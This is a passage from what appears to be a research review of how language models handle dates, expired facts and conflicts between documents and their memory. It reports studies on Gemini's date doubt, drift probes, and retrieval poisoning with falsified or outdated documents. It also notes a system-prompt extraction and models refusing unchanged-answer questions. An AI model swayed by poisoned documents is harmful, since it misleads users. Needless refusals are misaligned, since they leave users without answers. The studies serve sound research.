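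The base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for only 4% of the prompts, and a real but older answer for 81%. After SFT, the models refused more than half of the prompts, and the share of current answers rose to 25%. The answers did not all fit any single year, and the years they implied were scattered. So the base models could use tenses that put the present in 2023 or 2024 while naming people and places from years earlier.

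An earlier paper, *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024), found the same lag on a larger scale. It used 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. The researchers compared a model's answers with the correct ones for every year. LLaMa2, which has a cutoff of September 2022, best matched the answers for 2019. The researchers attribute this to pretraining, which mixes text from many years and does not train the model to favor the latest version of a fact.

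The researchers then changed the model's default year. In one method, they added "as of year y, the answer is" to each question, along with a few examples of answers for that year. In another, they fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions with the answers for a chosen year, without mentioning the year. They favoured questions the model could already sometimes answer correctly, to change which knowledge it used without teaching it new facts. Both methods worked, but fine-tuning worked better. It improved the score for 2022 by up to 62% on questions the model had not seen in training. Fine-tuning towards 2010 raised the score for that year to as much as 2.8 times the original.

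This shows that a model can hold several versions of a fact and that something like a default year affects which one it gives. A date in the prompt also affected which stored facts LLaMa2 gave, and in the Vietnamese test a date from after the reform brought out the new provinces. These results complicate the pessimistic reading of what van Adrichem and colleagues found about tense, which may not hold for office holders. They didn't vary the date in the prompt when they asked about the 18 facts, so their results can't settle this.

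Like the model that had never read about Meyer, a model that assumes the correct year by default still can't know about a change that its training text didn't cover. For later changes, it has to use the date to infer instead that the latest information it has may be out of date.

### Date confusion in Gemini

Some models are given the right date and openly doubt it, as Gemini 3.0 Pro did in the exchanges that jefftk published. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies how models work internally, traced this behaviour to its source in training in an informal post of June 2026, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*

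The team defines date confusion as a statement, in the model's reasoning or answer, expressing doubt that the year is really 2026. They measured it with 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026. Another model judged whether each response contained such doubt, and the score is the percentage that did. Because the score counts only expressed doubt, a model could score zero and still write a summary that treats a former office holder as the current one.

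The team wanted to know why removing bad examples from SFT data so often fails to remove the behaviour they illustrate. Developers frequently use one model, the teacher, to write the answers that another model, the student, learns to imitate. The student here was the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash, before any SFT. For the training prompts, the team took 10,000 at random from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2 that did not show date confusion. They then trained the student on the same prompts with four different sets of answers:

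- the original Olmo answers, which the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written
- answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro
- answers from Kimi K2.5
- answers from GLM 5.1

Date confusion persisted when the student learned from Gemini's answers, but not when it learned from the original Olmo answers. Kimi's and GLM's answers gave results like Olmo's. Since the student and the prompts were the same each time, the difference must have come from the answers. Students with higher-scoring teachers scored higher, though they scored below their teachers.

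The post also argues against subliminal learning as an explanation. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher's traits from examples unrelated to those traits, but this normally requires both models to have started from the same initial weights, which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not.

### Replacing answers and deleting them

Next the team looked for the examples responsible for the date confusion. When they mixed Gemini and Olmo answers at random, the confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, which suggests that a handful of examples did not cause it. They then picked out 734 prompts where at least one of the two answers mentioned a date, and tried four combinations.

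| The 734 date prompts | The other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini answers | Olmo answers | Present |
| Olmo answers | Gemini answers | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini answers | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo answers | Absent |

Gemini's answers to about 7% of the prompts were enough to teach the student to doubt dates, and replacing those answers with Olmo's removed the behaviour. Deleting the same prompts made almost no difference, because the student still learned the behaviour from the remaining Gemini answers, none of which the filter had flagged as mentioning a date.

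A plausible reason is that an Olmo answer shows the student what to do with a date. If the prompt is deleted instead, the student has to generalise from Gemini's other answers, which apparently lean towards doubt. The team suggests that date confusion comes most strongly from the date prompts but also fits Gemini's general character, so it returns when those prompts are removed. They say they do not know whether the student infers a whole character from the examples or generalises from milder doubts that the filter missed.

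Filters fail for more ordinary traits too. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, filtered the SFT data of OLMo models to remove habits such as using bold type and the phrase "your feelings are valid". The filtering had little effect on most of these habits.

The team also tested other groups of prompts, such as those where either model refused or played a role. The group most relevant to suspected tests was the 2,327 prompts for which an answer mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. Changing these answers affected date confusion no more than the team would expect from the overall share of Gemini answers, so in this experiment doubt about the date did not come mainly from examples where a model suspected a simulation.

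### How far the result reaches

Google DeepMind calls its results preliminary. The student and the teacher that passed on the behaviour are both Gemini models, and the team chose the groups of prompts by guessing what might matter. Training on 10,000 borrowed prompts also differs from the process that produces a commercial Gemini model.

There is some reason to think the difference is not fatal. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared Gemini models that had only pretraining and SFT with the released versions, which also went through stages such as reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The two behaved much alike on a range of safety tests. The team does not extend this claim to other model families and says it may not hold for later versions of Gemini.

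A commenter on Google DeepMind's post questioned how unusual Gemini is in doubting dates. The commenter had quickly tested two of Google's open models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, alongside Qwen 3.5 27B, and found that the Gemma models doubted dates, but not much more than Qwen did. The commenter also asked the team to release the 800 prompts, which others need to repeat the measurement. A quick test with no published figures is weak evidence, but it suggests that some date confusion exists outside Google's models.

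Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested two of the commenter's three models, using prompts that told them what year it was. Qwen 3.5 27B always stated the year it was given, while Gemma 3 27B did so only 29.6% of the time. If the commenter's impression is right, the two models differ far more in whether they repeat a year they are given than in whether they doubt a dated document. These may be separate abilities, although most of the prompting test used years much further from the present than 2026.

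Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, searched for the system-prompt dates that would most disrupt six open models. Only two models, both from Meta's Llama 3 family, lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy, up to 36.5 percentage points on a multiple-choice test. Most of the loss came from refusals to answer, and the responses often expressed doubt about the date, in one case the year 3846. Llama's standard prompt prints a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 directly above the date, which makes a distant year look especially odd. But the year alone did not explain the loss. When the researchers fixed the day at 14 July, no year from 1 to 9999 reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on that test by more than 5.2 points. No date they tried from 2024 to 2026 caused a significant loss in any model.

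### Stating one date and reasoning from another

Together, the two main studies suggest that what a model writes about the date depends heavily on SFT, while its use of verb tense comes from pretraining and is harder to change. All the Gemini students started from the same pretrained weights, so if SFT affected them as it affected OLMo2, they ended up with about the same associative year, whether or not they later doubted dates. In that case, an old sense of the present would not be enough to cause date confusion, and a student would also have to learn from its examples to distrust later dates. This is an inference, because nobody has measured both associative year and date confusion in the same model.

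Removing a model's expressed doubt about the date may therefore not correct its outdated reasoning. A developer could replace the teacher's answers and get a model that summarises a 2026 document without questioning it and states the date correctly, but still assumes that the officials it learned about in training are in office. A model might also write a paragraph of doubt about the date and then give the right name, as Gemini did with Pete Hegseth.

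Neither study measures how a date belief affects beliefs about alliances or offices. To test this, researchers could give a model true reports of changes after its cutoff, vary only the date in the prompt, and ask for the probability that each report is true. For an office with a hazard rate of 0.25 per year, moving the date from one month after the cutoff to 18 months after it should raise the prior probability that the office has changed hands from 2% to 31%. A model that stated the new date but left its probabilities unchanged would still be reasoning from the old date.

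Such an experiment would need a control, because changing the date also changes some answers that have nothing to do with time. Zahran and colleagues gave six models mathematics, coding, multiple-choice and instruction-following tasks under nine dates between 2024 and 2026. Between two of these dates, a median of 6.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong, but overall accuracy shifted by only 2.3 points because the switches largely cancelled out. Moving the date by a single day switched 4.3% of the answers, about as many as changing how many prompts the computer processes at once. A few changed verdicts on reports about mayors would therefore prove little. The probabilities would have to rise with the time elapsed, and more for mayors than for capital cities.

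## Whether a model can tell that a fact has expired

A model can avoid misleading the resident of the invented town even without the new mayor's name. If it assigned lower confidence to facts that may have changed, it could search, or add that Ana Ruiz may have left office since January 2025. This only works if the model internally distinguishes beliefs that may have expired from those that still hold.

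Elbadry and colleagues looked for such a signal in six models with 2 to 9 billion weights. Each of their 3,511 questions names a year. They compared every answer with the dated list of holders and sorted the results into five knowledge states. The examples come from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has a cutoff of September 2022.

| State | Question | Answer | Correct answer | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
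| Stable-correct | Who chairs the Bank of England in 2014? | Carney | Carney | Nothing |
| Anachronism | Who owns Dynabook in 2020? | Toshiba | Sharp | The owner changed before the cutoff, but the model names an earlier one |
| Stale-recall | Who coaches PSG in 2026? | Tuchel | Luis Enrique | The coach changed after the cutoff, and the model names one who had left before it |
| Obsolete-current | Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024? | Wolf | Shapiro | The governor changed after the cutoff, and the model names the one in office at the cutoff |
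| Confabulation | Who coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026? | Bilić | Jelavić | The coach changed after the cutoff, and the model names someone who never held the job |

The answers Toshiba, Tuchel and Wolf were all once correct, so each is stale recall in the ordinary sense. The researchers use the term only for cases like Tuchel's, which are called "older-holder answers" below. A belief that Ruiz is still mayor resembles the Wolf case, which the paper leaves out when it compares confidence.

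### Confidence in outdated answers

Entropy, one measure of a model's confidence, is low when the model puts most of its probability on one next word and high when it spreads the probability over many. Average entropy was 1.12 for stable-correct answers, 1.99 for older-holder answers and 2.93 for confabulations.

Confidence falls when an answer is out of date, but not reliably. About 31% of answers that named an earlier officeholder were more confident than the median correct answer, compared with the 50% expected if confidence were unrelated to whether an answer was out of date. A filter that rejected answers above the 80th percentile of entropy let through 55% of these outdated answers.

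Asking a model the same question several times doesn't reveal that a fact has expired, because a model with an outdated belief tends to give the same name each time. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a more general reason, which is that an uncertainty score describes one fixed version of a model. The model is therefore exactly as sure of "Ruiz" the day after the handover as the day before.

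### Training a probe to detect drift

A linear probe multiplies each internal number in one layer of a model by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Elbadry and colleagues took these numbers from the start of each answer, fitted the weights to examples labelled "drifted" or "not drifted", and tested the probe on facts that were not used in the fitting.

They report the results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen drifted example scores higher than a randomly chosen undrifted one. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect probe would give 1.

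| Model | Cutoff | AUROC, drift probe | AUROC, entropy | Older-holder answers the entropy filter missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | September 2022 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 40% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | December 2023 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 37% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | June 2024 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 72% |
| Gemma-2 9B | June 2024 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 53% |
| Gemma-2 2B | June 2024 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 68% |

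Eleven existing methods, based on confidence or on signs that an answer is false, averaged between 0.49 and 0.57. This seems to conflict with the finding that entropy is higher for outdated answers than for correct ones, probably because the undrifted examples also included confabulations, which have high entropy too. Confidence therefore helps somewhat to distinguish an outdated answer from a correct one, but barely helps to distinguish a fact that has changed from one the model never knew.

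The comparison also favours the drift probe because it was the only method trained on drift labels. When the researchers trained one of the existing methods on the same labels, its average rose from 0.53 to 0.82.

### Drift, correctness and uncertainty

The researchers trained similar probes for correctness and uncertainty. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers. The cosine between two directions measures their overlap, where 0 means none and 1 or −1 means complete overlap. No pair had a cosine above 0.14 in absolute value, and the median for drift and uncertainty was 0.02.

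Small cosines are weak evidence on their own, because two random directions in Llama-2's 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.016. The researchers therefore removed the correctness and uncertainty directions from the activations and retrained the drift probe. Its AUROC changed by at most 0.001. Removing ten uncertainty directions changed it by at most 0.007.

These tests show that a probe can detect drift without relying on those directions, but they don't support the paper's stronger claim that any method based on correctness or uncertainty must be blind to drift. When the researchers used differences between group averages instead of trained probes, the drift direction overlapped with the uncertainty direction by as much as 0.60. They attribute the overlap to other differences between the groups, such as how familiar the subject is.

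### What could the probe be reading?

In the main test, every question is about a year after the cutoff, so the model should not know about the change that makes a fact count as drifted. The probe must be detecting either something that predicts the change or traces of text from after the stated cutoff.

| Possible cue | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model is naming a past holder | Compare anachronisms with older-holder answers | Excluded: average scores were negative for the former and positive for the latter in every model |
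| The probe has memorised particular facts | Test on different facts | Excluded in the main test |
| The year in the question | Use only years after the cutoff | Reduced |
| The type of relation | No results for each relation separately | Open |
| When the last known holder took office | None | Open |
| Thin coverage near the cutoff | Compare models with different cutoffs | Open |

A fact can only drift after the model's cutoff, so a probe could do well by checking whether the question mentions a late year. Restricting the test to later years lowered the AUROC by 0.07 on average, but a probe could still gain an advantage by giving higher scores to the later years within that range. At a hazard rate of 0.25 a year, about 17% of offices would have changed hands between Llama-2's cutoff and mid-2023, and 61% by mid-2026. Probes scored lowest on the three models with the latest cutoffs, which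 left at most two years of questions. This is consistent with probes still relying on the year, though there were also fewer drifted examples for these models.

The type of relation could account for much of the probe's score. Suppose, for illustration, that half the questions are about coaches, 80% of whom have been replaced, and half are about owners, 20% of whom have changed. A probe that recognised only the relation would reach an AUROC of 0.80. Ruling this out would require reporting how well the probe separates coaches who have been replaced from those who haven't.

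An officeholder's start date is another useful cue. A governor near the end of a final term will probably be gone two years later, but a new one probably won't. If the probe uses such cues, its output is a forecast, which would still be useful for deciding when to search.

### The same question, two cutoffs

Elbadry and colleagues argue that the probe reads a particular model's knowledge. To show this, they chose facts that had changed between two models' cutoffs and gave both models identical questions. A coach's departure in March 2023, for example, came after Llama-2's cutoff but before Mistral's. Across 12 pairs of models, the probe's score was higher for the model with the earlier cutoff 97.5% to 99.8% of the time.

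This rules out a single cue in the question that affects both scores equally. But each model had its own probe, trained on examples that the researchers labelled using that model's cutoff. Llama-2's probe was therefore trained to give high scores to changes from early 2023, and Mistral's to give them low scores. The two probes could disagree even if both models had the same information about the coach. The largest comparison also used 985 questions, more than the fifth of the dataset reserved for testing, so it probably included facts from the probes' training examples.

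The labels also depend on a single cutoff date for each model. Mistral's is September 2023 and Llama-3.1's is December 2023, so the labels count changes between those dates as known to Llama-3.1. But Pęzik and colleagues found that models frequently have several partial cutoffs, so Llama-3.1 may have learned about only some of those changes. In 99.2% of cases, its probe still gave a lower score than Mistral's. The result may be this consistent because the probes track the cutoff dates used in the labels more closely than what the models learned.

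A better test would be to train Mistral's probe on labels computed from Llama-2's cutoff. If it performed just as well, the probes would be detecting properties of the offices and questions rather than gaps in a particular model's knowledge.

### Stale recall and confabulation inside the model

Another probe distinguished older-holder answers from confabulations with an AUROC of 0.89 to above 0.99. This suggests that a model's activations differ between remembering a former coach and inventing one. The probe may partly be detecting how famous the club is, since a model is more likely to remember a past coach of PSG than one of NK Lokomotiva. Some samples were also small, with Qwen-2.5 giving only 18 older-holder answers.

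The two errors look much more alike in how the model builds up its answer. The researchers measured how much each layer added to the chosen word's score, and the patterns across layers for the two errors had correlations of 0.82 to 0.997. Correlation compares the shape of the patterns, not their size, so the result is compatible with the lower confidence of confabulations.

To test whether the models use the drift signal, the researchers removed and amplified it. They represented the signal as the average difference between older-holder and stable-correct answers about heads of government. Removing it changed none of 300 answers from Llama-2 and 4% to 9% of answers from three other models.

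Amplifying this direction lowered the score of the outdated name in all five models tested, while the current holder's score rose or stayed about the same. A model can only favour a successor it already links to the office. Llama-2 could do this for Pennsylvania because Josh Shapiro was a candidate for governor before its cutoff. But amplifying the direction also lowered the scores of invented names and, in three models, raised those of past holders when the original answer was correct. The researchers conclude that the direction represents competition between possible holders rather than whether a fact is outdated.

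A system could run a search whenever the drift score is high. Elbadry and colleagues write that this gives comparable accuracy with fewer searches, but their paper reports no results for it and elsewhere lists it as future work. The probe also requires access to a model's internal numbers, and nobody has shown that it works on the largest models.

### Changeable and permanent facts

A model that doesn't detect that a particular fact has changed might still recognise it as the kind of fact that changes. Models also hold some information about when facts were true. In *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025), the average probability that 18 models gave to a fact was highest for the years when it was true and fell gradually for years further from that period.

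In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) compared changeable facts with permanent ones. They measured a model's confidence as the probability of the first word of its answer. As a control, they included permanent facts with several answers, such as a country's neighbours, because a changeable fact has also had several correct answers over time.

| Model | Permanent, one answer | Permanent, several answers | Changeable |
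|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Llama-2 Chat | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

Both versions were least confident about changeable facts, but the difference was much smaller in the chat version, the kind people use. The models also got changeable facts wrong more often, so some of the lower confidence may be because the questions were harder, rather than because the models expected the facts to change.

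A linear probe distinguished changeable facts from permanent ones with 74% to 89% accuracy, even for relations that were not in its training data. A classifier that used only the wording of the questions reached 60% to 64%, and differences in how often people write about the subjects didn't explain the result either. If models represent how changeable a relation is, the drift probe may be using a finer version of the same information.

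Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, asked 12 models whether the answer to a question would change. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.875, compared with 0.637 for random guessing. A small classifier trained for the task reached 0.906. But the models' measured uncertainty in their answers to 400 questions had a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.35 with whether those answers change. So a model can often recognise that an answer is temporary when asked, but its confidence in the answer only weakly reflects this.

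Judging whether an answer can change sometimes requires current knowledge too. The number of books an author has written can change while the author is alive but not normally afterwards, so a model that doesn't know the author has died may misjudge how long its count will stay correct.

### Predicting how long a fact will last

A yes-or-no label for whether a fact can change doesn't distinguish a football team's coach from a national border, since both can change. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* introduced a more precise task, fact duration prediction, in which a model estimates how long a fact will stay true. The best system's estimate was within three years of the correct duration for 65% of facts from real search questions, compared with 11% for a baseline that always guessed the average.

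The researchers then adjusted a question-answering model's confidence with the formula

adjusted confidence = original confidence × P(d ≥ m)

where d is the fact's predicted duration and m is the time since the model's training. For a model trained on data from 2018 and tested on answers from 2021, this halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.27 to 0.13. An adjustment that used perfect knowledge of which answers had changed reached 0.12. In another experiment, the system searched only when a change was at least 50% likely. It searched for 46% of questions and got 20.5% right, slightly more than the 19.6% for a system that always searched.

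The formula doesn't account for when the fact became true, which is a problem for offices with fixed terms. Ana Ruiz became mayor in May 2021, so a four-year term would end in May 2025. In autumn 2025, a model with a January 2025 cutoff is about nine months out of date. Because nine months is shorter than four years, the formula would barely lower the model's confidence that Ruiz is still mayor. A better rule would estimate how much of her term was left at the cutoff.

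The same paper shows that a blanket warning cannot replace such estimates. In 2023, GPT-4 declined to answer 95% of the questions whose answers had changed, but also 79% of those whose answers had not.

### From doubt to a search

Many current systems can search, and whether they do so is another sign of whether they recognise that a fact may have expired. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), which now includes tests from August 2026, put 288 questions to four models about roles and other facts that had changed since the models' cutoffs. GPT-5 searched on 92% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 94%, and the smaller GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 88% and 91%. Every answer that a model gave without searching was wrong.

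As a control, Kale also asked 783 questions about past facts that could no longer change. GPT-5 mini searched for 78% of them and Haiku for 87%. The rates above may therefore show only that the models search for most factual questions that mention a date or a role, whether or not the answer could have expired.

Even with a search tool, the models' overall accuracy on the changed facts was between 61% and 71%. They made errors mostly because they wrote poor queries or relied on poor sources. When Kale ran a Google search for each question and gave the models a summary of the top two results, accuracy rose to between 85% and 91%. On the questions about past facts, having a search tool made the models overconfident, and the average gap between their stated confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.08–0.14 to 0.17–0.27.

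Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, found evidence that a question's wording affects whether a model searches. They wrote 200 questions about news from two days in November 2025 and 200 about general knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of the news questions but only 1% of the general-knowledge questions. They searched for 98–99% of the news questions that contained a word such as "recent" or "2025", and for 77–82% of those that did not. Mistral Small searched for only 20% of the news questions. For most of the rest, it answered that it did not have enough information, so it may have recognised the gap without searching to fill it.

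The news questions mostly tested missing knowledge, not outdated beliefs. For example, a model has no old answer to a question about one day's fall in the price of a metal. Outdated beliefs are probably harder for a model to notice because it can still answer fluently, for instance by naming a former mayor.

Pletenev and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4o. Its decision to search correlated more strongly with whether the answer to a question changes over time (at least 0.66) than with any measure of uncertainty (at most 0.36). An instruction could produce this behaviour even if the model were not uncertain about the particular fact. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces a system prompt extracted from GPT-4.1 mini that includes an instruction to search for news, prices, policies and other information that changes often.

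A rule based on the user's question would not help with the council notice. The resident asks for a summary of bin collections, which gives the model no reason to look up the mayor. The old belief becomes relevant only when the model reads Paul Meyer's name in the signature.

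## How models weigh a document against what they remember

Paul Meyer's name under the council notice indicates that he is mayor, but the weights of a model with a January 2025 cutoff still encode Ruiz as mayor. This is a knowledge conflict, meaning that a document in the model's input contradicts its parametric knowledge, the information stored in its weights.

A model can get such a conflict wrong by rejecting a document that is true and newer than its memory, as ChatGPT did with the news about Maduro. It can also trust a document that is out of date. Suppose a newer model has learned that Grace Osei became mayor in March 2026, and a search returns a council page from 2023 signed by Ana Ruiz. If the model then names Ruiz as the current mayor, it makes a mistake it would have avoided by relying on its memory.

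A simple remedy for either failure makes the other worse. Telling a model to trust its documents would correct its answer about Meyer but make its answer about Osei wrong. An experiment that tests for only one of these failures can therefore make a model that accepts documents too readily look well informed, or one that relies too heavily on memory look careful.

### Correction, persistence and margin

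*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called PAVE that covers both. Seven models acted as fact-checkers. The researchers first asked each model several times whether a claim was true, without giving it evidence. They counted a verdict as confident if the model gave it every time. Then they showed the model evidence against its verdict, using accurate evidence if the verdict was wrong and evidence that GPT-4o had rewritten to be false if it was right.

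The correction rate is the share of wrong verdicts that a model puts right after reading accurate evidence. The persistence rate is the share of right verdicts that it keeps after reading false evidence. The margin combines them:

margin = correction rate + persistence rate − 1

Suppose a model judges 100 claims and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. When shown accurate evidence, it corrects 10 of the 40 wrong verdicts (25%). When shown false evidence, it keeps 42 of the 60 right verdicts (70%). The margin is 0.25 + 0.70 − 1 = −0.05. It is negative because false evidence changed 30% of the right verdicts, while accurate evidence changed only 25% of the wrong ones.

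A model that ignored every document would have a correction rate of 0 and a persistence rate of 1, so its margin would be zero. A model that accepted every document would also have a margin of zero. A negative margin means that a model is swayed more readily by falsehoods than by the truth.

| Model | Kept confident right verdicts | Corrected confident wrong verdicts | Margin | Accepted true claims about later events |
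|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 41% | +0.235 | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% | +0.085 | 26% |
| Phi-4 | 49% | 43% | −0.004 | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 30% | −0.115 | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 26% | −0.190 | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 25% | −0.521 | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 31% | −0.661 | 97% |

The published margins look more extreme than the definition allows because each is the sum of two margins, one for confident verdicts and one for uncertain ones. Pooling all of each model's verdicts gives about +0.14 for DeepSeek-V3, which still ranks first, and −0.36 for Llama 3 8B, which still ranks last.

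Knowing more did not protect a model from false evidence. Qwen3-32B judged 88% of the claims correctly from memory, compared with 64% for DeepSeek-V3. After the researchers showed each model false evidence about the claims it had judged correctly, Qwen was right on only 45% of all claims, about the same as DeepSeek. Size did help within the Llama 3 family, where the 70-billion-parameter version reached a margin of +0.50.

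### True claims about events after the cutoff

The last column of the table comes from the part of PAVE most similar to the cases of denial. Sun, Shang and colleagues collected 3,995 true claims from Wikipedia's current events page about events in 2024 and 2025, all after the models' cutoffs. They kept only claims that the models had judged false from memory. Phi-4 rejected 95% of the claims every time it was asked, and GPT-4o-mini rejected 86% every time. The researchers then showed the models the sources that Wikipedia cites.

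They conclude that models generally fill gaps and update outdated knowledge more readily than they correct confident errors about older matters. Three models clearly fit this pattern. When given accurate evidence, Llama 3 8B corrected 95% of its confident denials of new events but only 31% of its other confident errors. Qwen3-32B corrected 91% and 30%, and GPT-4o-mini 54% and 25%. This would make sense if a model has nothing specific in memory about a new event and denies it mainly for that reason.

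But the difference was small for DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-7B, and it was reversed for the other two models. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected 29% of its confident denials of new events and 44% of its other confident errors. Phi-4 corrected 24% and 43%, respectively. Counting uncertain verdicts as well, both models rejected about three quarters of the true claims even with a supporting source. The sources did not outweigh the low prior plausibility these models gave the news.

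Llama's 97% may also overstate how well it uses evidence. Every claim about a new event was true, so a model that answered "supported" whenever it was given a document would have scored 100%. That behavior would also explain Llama's poor results on the older claims, many of which were false. Adding false claims about new events would show whether Llama was using the document or answering "supported" regardless of its contents.

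PAVE starts from claims that models had already denied, so it does not measure how often they deny new events. *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring this. It tested models, without giving them evidence, on about 20,000 true and false claims from Chinese fact-checking sites. Average accuracy was 77% on claims from before a model's cutoff and 70% on later ones. Some of the smallest models labelled most claims as misinformation, which suggests that they rejected whatever they did not recognise.

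Guo and colleagues also read the models' explanations for a sample of 200 time-sensitive claims per model and found that 75% contradicted the facts, for example by stating that Joe Biden is the current president. On average, the models acknowledged a knowledge cutoff less than 30% of the time, although Yi-large did so more than 95% of the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the contrast suggests that developers can train models to mention a cutoff. A model that does so may still be wrong about the president, but it gives the user a reason to check.

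### How believable the document is

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied how plausible the evidence in a knowledge conflict was. They started with questions that have two well-supported answers and identified the answer each model consistently gave. They then paired each question with a passage that agreed with the model, made a plausible case for the other answer, or contradicted the model implausibly. If a model attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, the plausible passage might attribute them to the pull of Mars, and the implausible one to a dance party.

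When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, it gave its usual answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. A plausible passage therefore often changed the model's answer even when the model had been told to ignore it.

This seems to favor accurate reports, which usually read as plausible. But a model with outdated beliefs judges plausibility by those beliefs, and it may rate the capture of a president closer to the dance party than to the pull of Mars. The experiment can't show how plausible a model would find startling but true reports like the news from Caracas, because its implausible passages were absurd and false.

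The opposite instruction, to rely only on the passage, did not work perfectly either. Under it, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its memory than when the two agreed. The models showed no strong preference for plausible contradictions over implausible ones in this task, and plausibility had its clearest effect when they were supposed to use their memory.

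The same bias can distort research on outdated beliefs, since many studies use one model to grade another's answers. Sun, Bai and Dredze compared GPT-4o's grades for 50 answers with human grades. Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and a person and 0.90 between two people. In some of the disagreements, GPT-4o marked an answer wrong because it contradicted what GPT-4o had learned in training, even though the answer matched the reference. A grader with an old training cutoff might mark the name of a new prime minister wrong for the same reason.

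### Stubborn models and receptive models

Older studies disagree about how models handle these conflicts. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, compares a 2021 study, in which models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, with a 2024 study, in which they followed the document about 96% of the time. He argues that the documents differed in quality. The 2021 researchers swapped a single name in an existing passage, so the rest of the text still fit the original name. The 2024 researchers used fluent passages written to support the new answer.

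In his own experiment, he kept the document the same and varied the prompt around it. He asked five models 450 factual questions, many about films, and for each one gave them a single false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (the director was Gus Trikonis). In some runs, the models saw the sentence with the question. In others, they first answered from memory and then saw the sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed. For 100 of the questions, he also told the models to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often the models adopted the false answer.

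| Model | Sentence with the question | After answering from memory | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

Most of the models were more likely to stick to what they remembered if they had already answered the question, especially when the fact was well known. GPT-5.5 dropped its answer 95% of the time on the most obscure third of the questions and 71% of the time on the best-known third. Both conditions were present in the April arguments with ChatGPT, since it had already taken a position and the mayor of New York is famous. A model might be more likely to drop an outdated belief about a small town's mayor.

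Every sentence in this experiment was false, so each switch counts as a mistake. The same readiness to switch would help a model reading about Paul Meyer. The facts were also permanent, such as who directed a film. A model that separates changeable facts from permanent ones should give up an office holder's name more readily than a director's.

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved in nearly opposite ways in the two experiments. It adopted a false film credit 98% of the time, yet accepted only 26% of the true claims about new events in PAVE. The facts and documents differed, but the difference in task may also explain the gap. A model given a sentence followed by a question may rely on the sentence to answer, whereas a model asked to judge whether a claim is true may look for faults in it. Jeripity Venkata's results support this explanation, because changing the instruction had a larger effect than anything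 else he tried for most of the models. Whether a user writes "summarise this notice" or "is this true?" may therefore matter as much as the model's cutoff.

### Documents that used to be right

An outdated document is harder to spot than a false one because its author was honest, its source may be official, and every sentence in it was once correct. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 rules and recommendations that official bodies later reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One example is the Chevron doctrine, under which American courts deferred to federal agencies for four decades until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024.

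The researchers first asked each question without a document. If the model gave the current answer, they asked again with a dated sentence recommending the old one. They call an answer poisoned if the outdated document changes it from right to wrong. This definition excludes questions on which the model's own memory was out of date.

With a neutral heading that gave only the document's year, old documents caused wrong answers to 30% of questions for Llama 3.1 8B and 37% for Qwen2.5 7B. When the researchers added an instruction to follow the documentation if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. For each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none. The percentages are rough because they are based on 53 and 51 medical questions, and both models are small.

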